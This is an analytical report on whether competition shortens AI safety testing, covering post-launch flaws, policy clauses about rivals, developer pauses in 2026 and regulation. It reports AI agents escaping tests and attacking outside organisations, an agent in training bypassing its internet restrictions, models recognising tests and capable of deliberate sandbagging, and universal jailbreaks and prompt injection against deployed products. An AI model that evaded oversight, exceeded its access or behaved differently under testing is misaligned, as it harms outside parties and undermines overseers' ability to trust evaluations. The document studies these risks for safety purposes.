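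Of the three newspaper accounts about OpenAI, the Financial Times article most directly links competition to testing time. According to The Decoder, its sources said OpenAI wanted to release faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. Another source blamed demand for the technology, which would exist even without a rival. The testers among the sources would know how many days they had, but not necessarily why executives chose that number. The Washington Post's article names no rival as the reason for GPT-4o's launch date, and the executives in the New York Times account spoke only of releasing on time.

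OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, brought the launch forward to beat Google, and that this compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. OpenAI denies responsibility for the death.

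The Washington Post had already reported the week of testing, and the launch date is on record. The new claims in the allegation are that OpenAI moved the date because of Google and had planned much longer tests. The representative's remark that the team knew in April that time would be tight is consistent with these claims, but also with the model being ready later than planned. Internal schedules could settle the question if they become public through the lawsuit.

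Close launch dates are, by themselves, weak evidence that competition shortened testing. On 22 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and within hours OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI release cheaper AI even as safety fears grow*. A few hours is too short to test a new model, so whichever company was reacting must have had its product nearly ready. It might have been holding back a finished model, and its testers could then have had extra time. The article also mentions pressure to earn a return on huge investments, and Anthropic was expecting to list its shares within weeks. Either could hurry a launch even without a rival's announcement.

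Some models may need less testing because they differ little from the last one. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% chance of completing tasks of about 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, so giving testers 10 days with it after three weeks with GPT-5 seems reasonable. GPT-6 Sol and Luna were cheaper versions of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had launched earlier that month, so testers could probably reuse much of their work. The argument is much less convincing for o1-preview, which METR had for six days, because it introduced a new kind of model that reasons at length before answering.

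Larger teams could also have made up for some lost days. OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts to test GPT-4, while Microsoft alone had more than 70 people test GPT-5 for several weeks. These figures don't include the hours each person worked, so they can't show whether a shorter testing period meant less testing.

Outside evaluators may also have too many models to test. NDTV cites Nikkei's count of 16 models from ten Chinese companies in September 2026 and puts launches and updates from the main US developers at 10 to 12 or more. Testing each of 12 US releases for three weeks within that month would take about nine teams working at once. Many of those releases were variants that didn't need a full evaluation, but a group with two teams would still have to turn some developers away or work faster. Competition may be a cause here too, because it encourages developers to release more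 often.

METR's time with OpenAI's models tripled between February and August 2025, when the company had plenty of competitors, so rivalry alone can't explain the change. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, gave Axios a different explanation for short testing windows: developers let outsiders test unreleased models voluntarily, so evaluators have to "stay on their good side". An evaluator that demands a month may get no access next time. Even a developer with no rivals could offer only a few days, and evaluators would have little power to ask for more.

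## Flaws found in AI products after launch, and whether longer testing would have caught them

Longer testing helps only if testers find flaws and someone acts on them. Flaws found after launch fall into three groups: those the developer knew about and shipped anyway, those testers could have found with more time, and those that appear only when huge numbers of people use the product. Sorting flaws into these groups depends heavily on developers' own accounts, and a company has a reason to say that nobody could have foreseen a flaw.

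### Flaws that developers knew about

An AI browser has an assistant that reads web pages and can click, type and send messages for the user, often in accounts the user is logged in to. This exposes it to prompt injection, because any page may contain a stranger's instructions that the assistant might follow. Three companies released such products within four months in 2025. Perplexity launched its Comet browser in July, Anthropic began a trial of a Claude extension for Chrome with 1,000 subscribers in August, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas in October.

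When the trial began, Anthropic published test results showing that attacks succeeded 23.6 percent of the time without its new defences and 11.2 percent with them. At 11.2 percent, at least one of six such attacks would succeed about half the time. The day after Atlas came out, OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem".

Both companies therefore knew about the problem, and more testing would only have confirmed it. To fix it before launch, they would have had to wait for a solution that nobody had, while competitors released their own browsers. To limit the damage, Anthropic kept its trial small, and OpenAI gave Atlas a mode in which the assistant cannot use the user's logged-in accounts.

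In December 2025 OpenAI said prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved, and compared it to online scams. In February 2026 it added an optional Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT, which restricts contact with outside systems so that a successful attacker can steal less. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, still includes prompt injection among its robustness tests.

OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 knowing that skilled attackers could probably get past its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute tested the safeguards in several rounds and each time found *universal jailbreaks*, which work on many different prohibited requests without redesign. OpenAI worked to block the ones the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones. OpenAI thinks every model probably has some, and aims to make them slow and expensive to find. It also knew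 that its monitoring system, which checks conversations for dangerous content, had gaps. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the system caught about 95 percent of the biological cases and 81 percent of the cyber cases.

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a less clear case. It made ChatGPT sycophantic, flattering users, endorsing their doubts and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days into the rollout. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some expert testers had said before launch that the model felt slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI considered holding the update back, and later admitted that releasing it was the wrong decision.

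OpenAI says it did not catch the problem before launch, and the testers had complained about tone and style without identifying sycophancy. But their complaints were enough to make the company consider stopping the release, so this flaw fits best among those known before launch. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the company's biggest mistake was relying on the automated tests and the user trial over the testers' judgment.

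A longer trial of the same kind would probably not have changed the decision to release the update. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it used the same kind of rating to judge the trial. If users reward flattery, another month of ratings would only have measured that preference more precisely. A test for sycophancy could have helped. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, but the release process did not include such a test.

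The case exposed a gap in OpenAI's release process, although flattery isn't a security vulnerability. The tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and no rule required the company to stop a launch when experienced testers were uneasy. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over a model's behaviour even when the measurements look good.

### Flaws that testers could have found

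In January 2025, soon after the R1 model made the Chinese company DeepSeek famous, researchers at the cloud-security firm Wiz examined DeepSeek's public systems. Within minutes they found a database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It contained more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys to DeepSeek's services. Wiz told DeepSeek, which promptly closed the database.

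The account of DeepSeek's exposed database comes from a company that sells protection against such mistakes, but DeepSeek's quick repair suggests that the exposure was real. The log entries went back to 6 January, two weeks before R1 came out, though this doesn't show when the database became public. Catching a flaw that outsiders can find in minutes doesn't require a longer test period. DeepSeek needed to run a routine scan and keep repeating it, because one wrong setting can expose a database long after launch.

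Wiz blames DeepSeek's open database on how quickly companies are adopting AI. Wiz may be right, but it offers no evidence from inside DeepSeek about why nobody noticed the problem, and a company with no rivals could make the same mistake.

Comet's first widely reported flaw let a web page take control of the browser's assistant and use it to reach the user's accounts. Brave, which makes a rival browser, told Perplexity about the flaw sixteen days after the launch, then found that Perplexity's first fix was incomplete. Prompt injection of this kind was already a familiar problem, so a tester looking for it could probably have found this example before launch, just as a tester could have found the jailbreak that a student used on Bing Chat within about a day. Brave had a commercial reason to examine Comet and publicise what it found. Competition can therefore add to a product's testing after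 launch, even if it shortened the testing beforehand.

### A leak that needed many users at once

On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI traced the leak to a bug in redis-py, a free software library its servers used to fetch stored information about users. The servers reused a shared pool of connections. If someone's request stopped after the server asked for data but before it collected the answer, the answer stayed in the connection and could go to the next person who used it. This usually caused an error, but occasionally the data matched the type the next request expected, and the server treated it as valid.

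At 1 a.m. that day, OpenAI had changed its server in a way that caused a burst of cancelled requests. Over the next nine hours, the bug may have exposed payment-related information about 1.2 percent of active ChatGPT Plus subscribers, including names, email addresses and the last four digits of credit card numbers, but not full card numbers.

Of these cases, the leak comes closest to a flaw that only mass use reveals. The bug appeared only when many requests shared connections and some of those requests stopped at the wrong moment, so a few dozen people trying the product separately could have missed it for months. More testing before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 would probably not have helped, because OpenAI made the change that triggered the leak almost four months later.

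OpenAI could have tested the changed server with simulated traffic before using it for real customers, and the resulting errors might have led engineers to the bug. Even without finding the bug, OpenAI could have made it much less harmful by checking that data from the store matched the user who had requested it, as it did after the leak. Threat modeling could have led the company to add these checks earlier, since mixing up customers' data is an obvious danger in a service with millions of accounts.

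### When the developer disputes the flaw

Claude Fable 5 is harder to classify because Anthropic did not accept that the reported problem was serious. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored access on 1 July, after the government lifted the order.

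Anthropic understood the government's concern to be a possible jailbreak, which it called narrow, and said that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, offered the same level of capability. According to a statement quoted by the blog Awesome Capital (2026), Anthropic had worked with the US government, the UK institute, private companies and its own staff before the launch to attack Fable's safeguards for "thousands of hours in total". CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* adds that, by Anthropic's account, none of these testers found a universal jailbreak.

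If the reported jailbreak was a real flaw, testers could have found it with more time, because nothing in Anthropic's description suggests that finding it required millions of users. But a tester might have seen the same behaviour before launch and judged it harmless, as Anthropic did afterwards. More testing can't settle which of a model's answers are dangerous, so the developer and the government would have to agree on that first.

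### What an expert's time buys

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares how long the institute's experts took to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading models released six months apart. On the earlier model, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a weakness that was already public. The later model took more than 7 hours and required a new attack. Biological misuse is one of the areas that developers defend best.

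The Decoder reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also reports that jailbreaking OpenAI's newest chatbot took about six hours, and probably describes the same attack.

| Model | Type of misuse | Expert time to a universal jailbreak | Who gave the figure |
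|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier unnamed model, 2024–25 | Biological | 10 minutes | UK AISI |
| Later unnamed model, 2024–25 | Biological | Over 7 hours | UK AISI |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Cyber | 6 hours | The Decoder |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Not stated | None found in "thousands of hours" | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Cyber | Often within hours | OpenAI |

These figures don't form a trend, because they cover different types of misuse and testers had different access. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives about 5 hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse and only 10 minutes for other harmful content. The 6 hours for a cyber jailbreak in 2026 may therefore be an improvement, even though it is less than the 7 hours for biological misuse. The institute also measures only the time to find one working attack, not how many remain.

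An expert could find a universal jailbreak in seven hours, so a short test window can be long enough to reveal a serious flaw in a model's safeguards. Extra weeks are useful mostly for repairing such flaws and attacking the repaired version. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after the six-hour attack, but the retesting was incomplete, and the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

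The Fable result would be a large improvement if it is correct. If testers spent 2,000 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, and would find them at a steady average rate, then finding none implies with 95 percent confidence that one takes more than about 670 hours to find on average. That is nearly a hundred times as long as in the 2025 test. But 2,000 is only a guess at what "thousands" means, the result is Anthropic's own claim, and testers probably spent some of the time on other things.

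More hours of automated testing don't necessarily replace an expert. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, equivalent to running about 800 of these chips day and night for five weeks. The best attack it found initially completed 10 percent of a set of cyber tasks, but none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. Four private companies also tested the safeguards for over a month, and OpenAI says that before launch it fixed everything they found. The UK institute's experts still found universal jailbreaks in every round.

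OpenAI showed the testers the exact wording of its rules, the monitoring system's reasoning and which messages it had flagged, none of which a real attacker would see. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research non-profit FAR.AI, was more reassuring. It found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol or Fable 5 at an estimated cost below $14,000, but it did for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The cost of an attack varied more than a hundredfold across the four models. The differing results for GPT-5.6 suggest that deeper access can help testers find much more in the same time, though the two groups also used different attacks.

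Developers can't assume that more capable models will resist attacks better. The UK institute found that a model's score on a common test of scientific knowledge explained only about 10 percent of the variation in its resistance to attack. Developers' effort on safeguards seemed to matter more. Effort on one model can also help the next. For example, OpenAI tests new models against jailbreaks found in earlier ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

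That is a large improvement against attacks OpenAI knows about, but weaker evidence of protection against new ones. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Such a technique can make earlier estimates of how long an attack takes obsolete, including estimates for models already in use.

### Learning from a staged release

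Developers argue that some testing has to happen after release. OpenAI calls its approach "iterative deployment", which means starting with cautious restrictions and adjusting them as it learns from real use. A staged release can begin with employees and selected partners, move to a small share of users, and then reach everyone. The developer can stop or go back at each step.

Small tests can miss problems that are rare or depend on how people use the product. OpenAI estimated that 8.6 in every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol would violate its rules on harassment. At that rate, someone who read 1,000 ordinary replies would have only about an 8 percent chance of seeing a violation, while a trial with a million replies would produce about 86. Users also differ more than testers do. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* notes that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, across every culture,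 and that no single default personality could suit them all.

But OpenAI made the harassment estimate before releasing the model. It took past GPT-5.5 conversations from users who allowed the use of their data, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and checked the results automatically. It tested the method by having GPT-5.5 rewrite replies from its own past conversations. The simulated rates of rule-breaking typically differed from the real ones by a factor of about 1.2. This test measures how faithful the simulation is, not how well it predicts a new model's behaviour, and OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5. If such forecasts are reliable, a developer can get some of the evidence that mass use would provide before exposing users to the new model.

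Old conversations also can't show what people will try once a model has new abilities, and they are a poor guide to what attackers will do, because attackers will adapt to the new model's defences. Small staged trials and beta tests are also poor guides to what attackers will do.

Users also bear the risk while the developer learns about a product's flaws. People who received the sycophantic version of GPT-4o had not volunteered to test a model that might encourage a bad decision. OpenAI recognised the problem within about two days of completing the rollout, changed the model's instructions that Sunday night, and took about another day to restore the earlier version. It then planned to offer some future versions to volunteers first. This is fairer to users, though volunteers can't consent for other people whom an attacker might use the model to harm.

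Once a developer releases an open-weight model, it can't recall the copies. Users can also cheaply remove the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests, and they can disable separate monitoring systems. According to Davies, jailbreaking an open-weight model takes about one-fifteenth the effort of jailbreaking a closed one. If the developer first ran the model on its own servers for several months, it would learn how ordinary users behave with it, but not what people will do after modifying it.

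### Models that suspect a test

Longer testing is less informative if a model behaves differently when it suspects a test. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic found signs that Claude Opus 5.5 often suspected it was being tested, and acknowledged that this made its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Forkast reports that Apollo Research saw similar signs in 41.1 percent of samples from GPT-6 Astra when the model was set to reason at length.

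Suppose a model takes a forbidden action in 1 percent of real tasks but never in tasks it classifies as likely tests. If it classifies 41 percent of the tests that way, testers will measure a rate of 0.59 percent. If it classifies all of them that way, testers will measure zero. Running the same tests for another week would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

A model may suspect that it is being tested without changing its behaviour. By late 2025 the UK institute had found that some models could deliberately do badly on tests when told to, but it had not detected any doing so unprompted. The problem also affects some test results more than others. If a jailbreak makes a model produce dangerous instructions, the safeguards have failed whether or not the model suspected a test. A refusal is weaker evidence that the safeguards work, because the model might be less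 careful with a real user.

Testers could use extra time to make their tests harder to distinguish from ordinary work, for example by basing them on past conversations. If a model often recognises tests, this would probably be more useful than repeating the ones it already recognises.

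## Developers' own rules on rivals, and the delays of 2026

A developer that wants another month to test a model has to decide what it will do if a rival releases a similar one first. Several AI companies have included that decision in the policies that set which safeguards a model needs. In 2026 some of them also held back models or stopped training for weeks, which provides some evidence of how they behave when waiting could hurt their business.

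### What the policies say about competitors

OpenAI put a clause about rivals into its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and The Decoder noted that the change came shortly after the reports of shortened testing. If another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to meet four conditions:

- confirm that the risks have really changed;
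- announce the adjustment publicly;
- judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Anthropic's equivalent document is the Responsible Scaling Policy. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, from February 2026, made pausing depend on Anthropic's lead, so the company would not have to stop if a competitor was close behind.

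OpenAI's exception applies only after a rival has released something dangerous, and it limits how far OpenAI can relax its rules. Anthropic's exception can apply even if the rival is testing carefully. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Unless a few months counts as a significant lead, Anthropic's policy would seldom require a pause.

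Google DeepMind and Meta referred to rivals less directly in their 2025 policies. Google DeepMind said its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which a model no longer does once a competitor has released one that can do the same.

### Whether one company's restraint makes a difference

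The argument for these clauses is that someone who wants help with a cyberattack will probably pick the least guarded model that can do the job. If a less guarded model that can do it is already available, a stricter developer prevents few attacks and may lose customers, along with the money and influence they bring.

This argument covers misuse by customers, but not damage that a model does during its developer's own tests. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July 2026 and attacked another company, what rivals had released made no difference to the harm.

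Small increases in risk can also add up. Suppose the first careless release creates a 10 percent chance of a serious attack within a year, and each later one adds a percentage point because some attackers can get hold of only one of the models. Five later developers could each reasonably say that one point is not a meaningful increase, but together they would raise the risk from 10 to 15 percent.

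Critics of the clauses fear that when one company uses its exception, others will use theirs in turn. OpenAI's fourth condition should prevent this if everyone adopts it and measures safeguards correctly. Suppose a careless developer's safeguards stop 50 percent of attacks. A developer whose safeguards stop 90 percent could relax them to 51 percent, but no further, and every other developer would face the same limit.

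But suppose the developers judge their own safeguards and overrate them by five points. The second developer aims for 51 percent and gets 46. The first, at 50, now has a less careful rival, so it aims for 47 and gets 42. Each round lowers the level by another four points, although both developers believe they are following the rule. A shared test of safeguards would stop the decline. Outside experts might also stop it if a public announcement gave them enough detail to object.

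When OpenAI's clause appeared, Fortune reported criticism from Max Tegmark and others. Tegmark is president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats from advanced AI. By September 2026 he was describing the companies' leaders as well-meaning people "trapped in this race to the bottom", according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*.

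### The delays in order

The table lists what Anthropic and OpenAI chose to hold back in 2026. It leaves out Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, which followed a government order.

| When | Developer | What it held back | Reason given | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | General release of Claude Mythos | The model's skill at cyberattacks | About 4 months |
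| August | OpenAI | Some training of models for release | Tighter safety standards | 2 weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned training run of this kind | Tighter safety standards | Until 28 August |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Safety and security work | End date unclear |
| September | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour | Open-ended |
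| November | Anthropic | Initial training of its next model | Security and alignment | At least 6 weeks |
| November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Detection of misuse not good enough | Open-ended |
| From November | Anthropic | Use of new models in building later ones | Risk of AI improving itself too fast | 14 days per model |

Anthropic held back Mythos and gave a preview only to selected organisations. In October Amodei wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post. Mythos is the clearest case of a developer delaying a release before a public failure forced it to, though the estimate of the lost lead is Amodei's own, made months later.

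The attack by OpenAI's agents became public in July. Over the next two months, Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed that their models had got into other organisations' systems during tests, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

OpenAI's August pauses affected *reinforcement learning*, a stage of training in which a model makes many attempts at tasks and learns from the scores. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company also stopped a significant number of projects involving cyberattacks or its next model, Astra, until they met a tougher security standard. OpenAI said it was tightening its standards generally, not only because of the July attack.

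The rule for restarting these projects resembled a release gate. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said people could not proceed with their work until it met the new requirements, for "as long as it takes", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. This gave the researchers a reason to finish the safety work, whereas a fixed two-week pause would have ended even if they had not finished it.

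The new monitoring may delay developers more than the pauses did. Constantin estimates its overhead at about 20 percent of computing power. If that applied throughout training, each ten-week run would take twelve weeks on the same machines.

It was also unclear who at OpenAI would check the models. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded in July the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained.

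OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at the start of September, within a week of restarting the large training run. Later that month, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*, a Turkish news article, says the pause followed further incidents. In one, an agent being trained found a gap in its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. In others, agents gained unauthorised access to government websites. At the end of November, it was still unclear whether the pause had ended.

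OpenAI's researchers also raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra, and on 28 September the company halted its release. That decision looks like progress compared with 2023, when Google launched Bard over its own reviewers' objections. But it was probably easier to make because OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra and two cheaper versions on sale.

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon two days later and limited access to it at first, but still released other models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

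### Anthropic's statement of 30 November

Eleven days after Anthropic became a listed company, Amodei announced its next delays. The company postponed *pretraining* from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large collection of text and other data. Amodei said no security incident had caused the delay, and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

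According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to security, monitoring and alignment (making a model behave as people intend), and was now shifting well over 100 people toward that work. It had set up restricted computers to protect its model *weights*, the numbers that determine how a model responds. A thief who copied them could run the model without Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic had also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though that number is hard to judge without details of how serious they were or how many remain.

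If 100 people work 40 hours a week for six weeks, they put in 24,000 hours, about a hundredth of the hours Microsoft's halt took in 2002. Anthropic is a much smaller company, and its staff may stay in their new jobs longer than six weeks. Still, most of its work continued, including smaller research projects and sales of existing models.

The 14-day rule applies to any new model that is more capable than earlier ones. During those 14 days, Anthropic will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei worries about *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build their own successors without people involved. He thinks current models cannot do this but later ones may soon be able to. The wait gives people time to study a model before Anthropic uses it to help build the next one.

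Most of the tests described so far take place before customers get a model. This rule sets aside time for testing before a company's own researchers can put the model to one particular use. That makes sense after a year in which unreleased models attacked outsiders. But Charnock and colleagues consider even three weeks short for outside evaluators. Anthropic's own testers may get more done because they can start sooner and know the model better.

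*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that goes further than Anthropic's own rule. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. If a developer produced a better model every four months, a 14-day wait would take up about an eighth of the time between models, and a 90-day wait would take up three-quarters.

Safety, security and alignment research is exempt from the 14-day rule, and Anthropic decides what belongs in those categories. Tech Trenches considers this a serious weakness. Some work, such as building a tool that finds errors in training code, could make the next model both safer and more capable.

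### Delaying training and lengthening tests

Postponing the start of training does not by itself give testers more time. Suppose Anthropic had planned to start training a model in November, finish in March, test it for four weeks and release it in April. If every date moves back six weeks, testers still get four weeks. If the company keeps the April date because a rival is about to launch, testers get no time at all. Engineers may still use the six weeks to improve the product, as Microsoft's did when they stopped writing features, but the benefit depends on whether the launch date moves too.

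Holding back a finished model gives testers more time, so Anthropic's pause on general releases and OpenAI's hold on GPT-6.1 Astra are the more relevant evidence on security testing. Neither company has published how many hours its testers spent on those models during the wait. OpenAI's September pause even stopped some evaluation because the tests had become dangerous.

Outsiders can see that a product has not been released, but they can't easily check a delay to pretraining. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining. A company could say it was delaying out of caution when the real reason was that its computers were not ready.

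Some earlier evidence suggests that Anthropic's delay was real. The company filed its prospectus, the document that tells investors about a share sale, on 26 October. Tech Trenches quotes a passage in which Anthropic reports having recently delayed pretraining "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, even this critic believes that Anthropic moved something in its schedule. The filing also shows that Anthropic decided on the delay at least five weeks before Amodei's essay, when the summer's incidents were more recent. Even if Amodei is right that no particular incident caused the delay, the incidents may have made it much easier to approve.

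### What waiting cost

The prospectus warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. Amodei also referred to "costly delays" in his essay, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Neither statement gives a figure for the cost.

A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead, and it may matter more than it used to. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay holds up as much progress as a twelve-week one would have then. The real loss should be smaller, since research continued during the wait.

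Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent to $106.45 on the day it announced the delay. The company had raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) put the rise in its headline. According to Tech Trenches, the index company MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes at the close that day, so funds that track those indexes had to buy them. The price therefore isn't a reliable measure of how much investors liked the six-week delay, though the rise makes it unlikely that they considered it a disaster.

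OpenAI said its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", again without giving a figure. It was short of computing power at the time. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that demand for Astra had led the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company short of computing power may lose less by pausing training, because it can use some of the same chips to serve paying customers. There is no evidence that OpenAI paused for this reason, but the shortage makes it harder to judge how much the pause hurt OpenAI.

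Both companies also continued to release products. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The delays affected what customers could buy much less than the headlines suggest. They still have some value, since the models still in development are the ones whose dangers nobody has measured. But the companies have mostly avoided the hardest test of their restraint, which is to have nothing new to sell while a rival does.

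### Pressure from employees

Some of the pressure to slow down came from the companies' own staff. In September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned because he feared that AI developers were building self-improving systems that could destroy humanity. His colleague Drake Thomas wrote that he would give up his shares for a one percent better chance of surviving. Companies have reason to listen to employees like these, who are expensive to replace and can join a competitor.

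Amodei thinks competition for staff can make the whole industry more careful. When a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks that person to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and thinks it works best when Anthropic is the leading company.

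thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company trying to lead for this reason also speeds up the race to build more powerful AI. Candidates may also praise the practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give other companies a false idea of its importance. Amodei acknowledges the tension with speed. His evidence is his own experience of hiring, and he does not say which practices rivals copied or whether any of them lengthened testing.

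### Calls to slow down together

A company that expects to lose ground by waiting has a reason to ask its rivals to wait too. In early September, Sam Altman told OpenAI's employees that a voluntary pause coordinated with other developers was possible but might be hard to agree on. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. The same day, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk agreed that development needed to slow down. Altman expected the change to have drawbacks but thought it was worthwhile, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

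They did not agree on a schedule. Altman and Amodei made the most specific promise, to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Amodei has since reported that this work has begun. According to thezvi, the evaluators have not received full employee access, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

Hours after Amodei's November essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI may surpass people, which developers could relax as safety methods improve. Developers would also have to show adequate safeguards before passing each new level of capability. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* explains that common standards are meant to keep careful companies from falling behind.

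These levels need a common measure, and OpenAI suggests *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that it is hard to compare across companies and misses improvements that come from letting a model reason for longer. OpenAI's published figures also come from its own private code, so outsiders can't verify them. Publishing capabilities could make a race more dangerous, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, unless the limits are binding. Altman and Brockman, unlike Amodei, don't propose anyone to enforce the limits.

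Many outside experts share the concern about racing. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts estimated a 16.6 percent chance that competition between developers or states would cause catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, over five years if nobody took further precautions. With practical precautions, that estimate fell below 10 percent, while the estimate for dangerous capabilities in general stayed above 10 percent. These estimates are opinions, and the categories overlap, since a race could end in a disaster that also counts as a cyberattack. But they suggest that experts consider competition one of the more manageable causes.

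Others distrust the companies' motives. President Trump said in September that the people raising these concerns were "bringing up things that won't happen". Some suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to postpone their share offerings for financial reasons. That explanation fits Anthropic poorly, since it went public about two months later. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that rules aimed at developers with large legal teams would let those developers write them and shut out everyone else.

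Le Pogam's objection has some merit. If complying with a law costs $20 million a year, a company with $40 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of it on compliance, while one with $100 million spends 20%. A law could exempt small companies, but a newcomer would lose the exemption just as it became a serious competitor.

A compulsory waiting period would also protect whoever is ahead. If a developer with a two-month lead waits 90 days alone, it ends up a month behind its nearest rival, but if both wait, it keeps its lead. A leader would want the rule to cover its rivals whether it cared only about safety or only about staying ahead, so Anthropic's request for such a law is weak evidence of its motives. Its decision to delay pretraining without waiting for rivals to do the same is better evidence, because the delay could have reduced its lead.

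## Laws, liability and customers that lengthen testing

A law can make all competing vendors delay release for testing, which no vendor can do alone. Lawmakers can set a minimum testing period, require software to pass a check before release, make vendors pay for more of the harm that flaws cause, or make them disclose how they tested. Most of the measures below let the vendor decide how long to test.

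| Measure | Works mainly through | Testing period |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Minimum window, release gate | 20 business days, given as an example |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Release gate | None |
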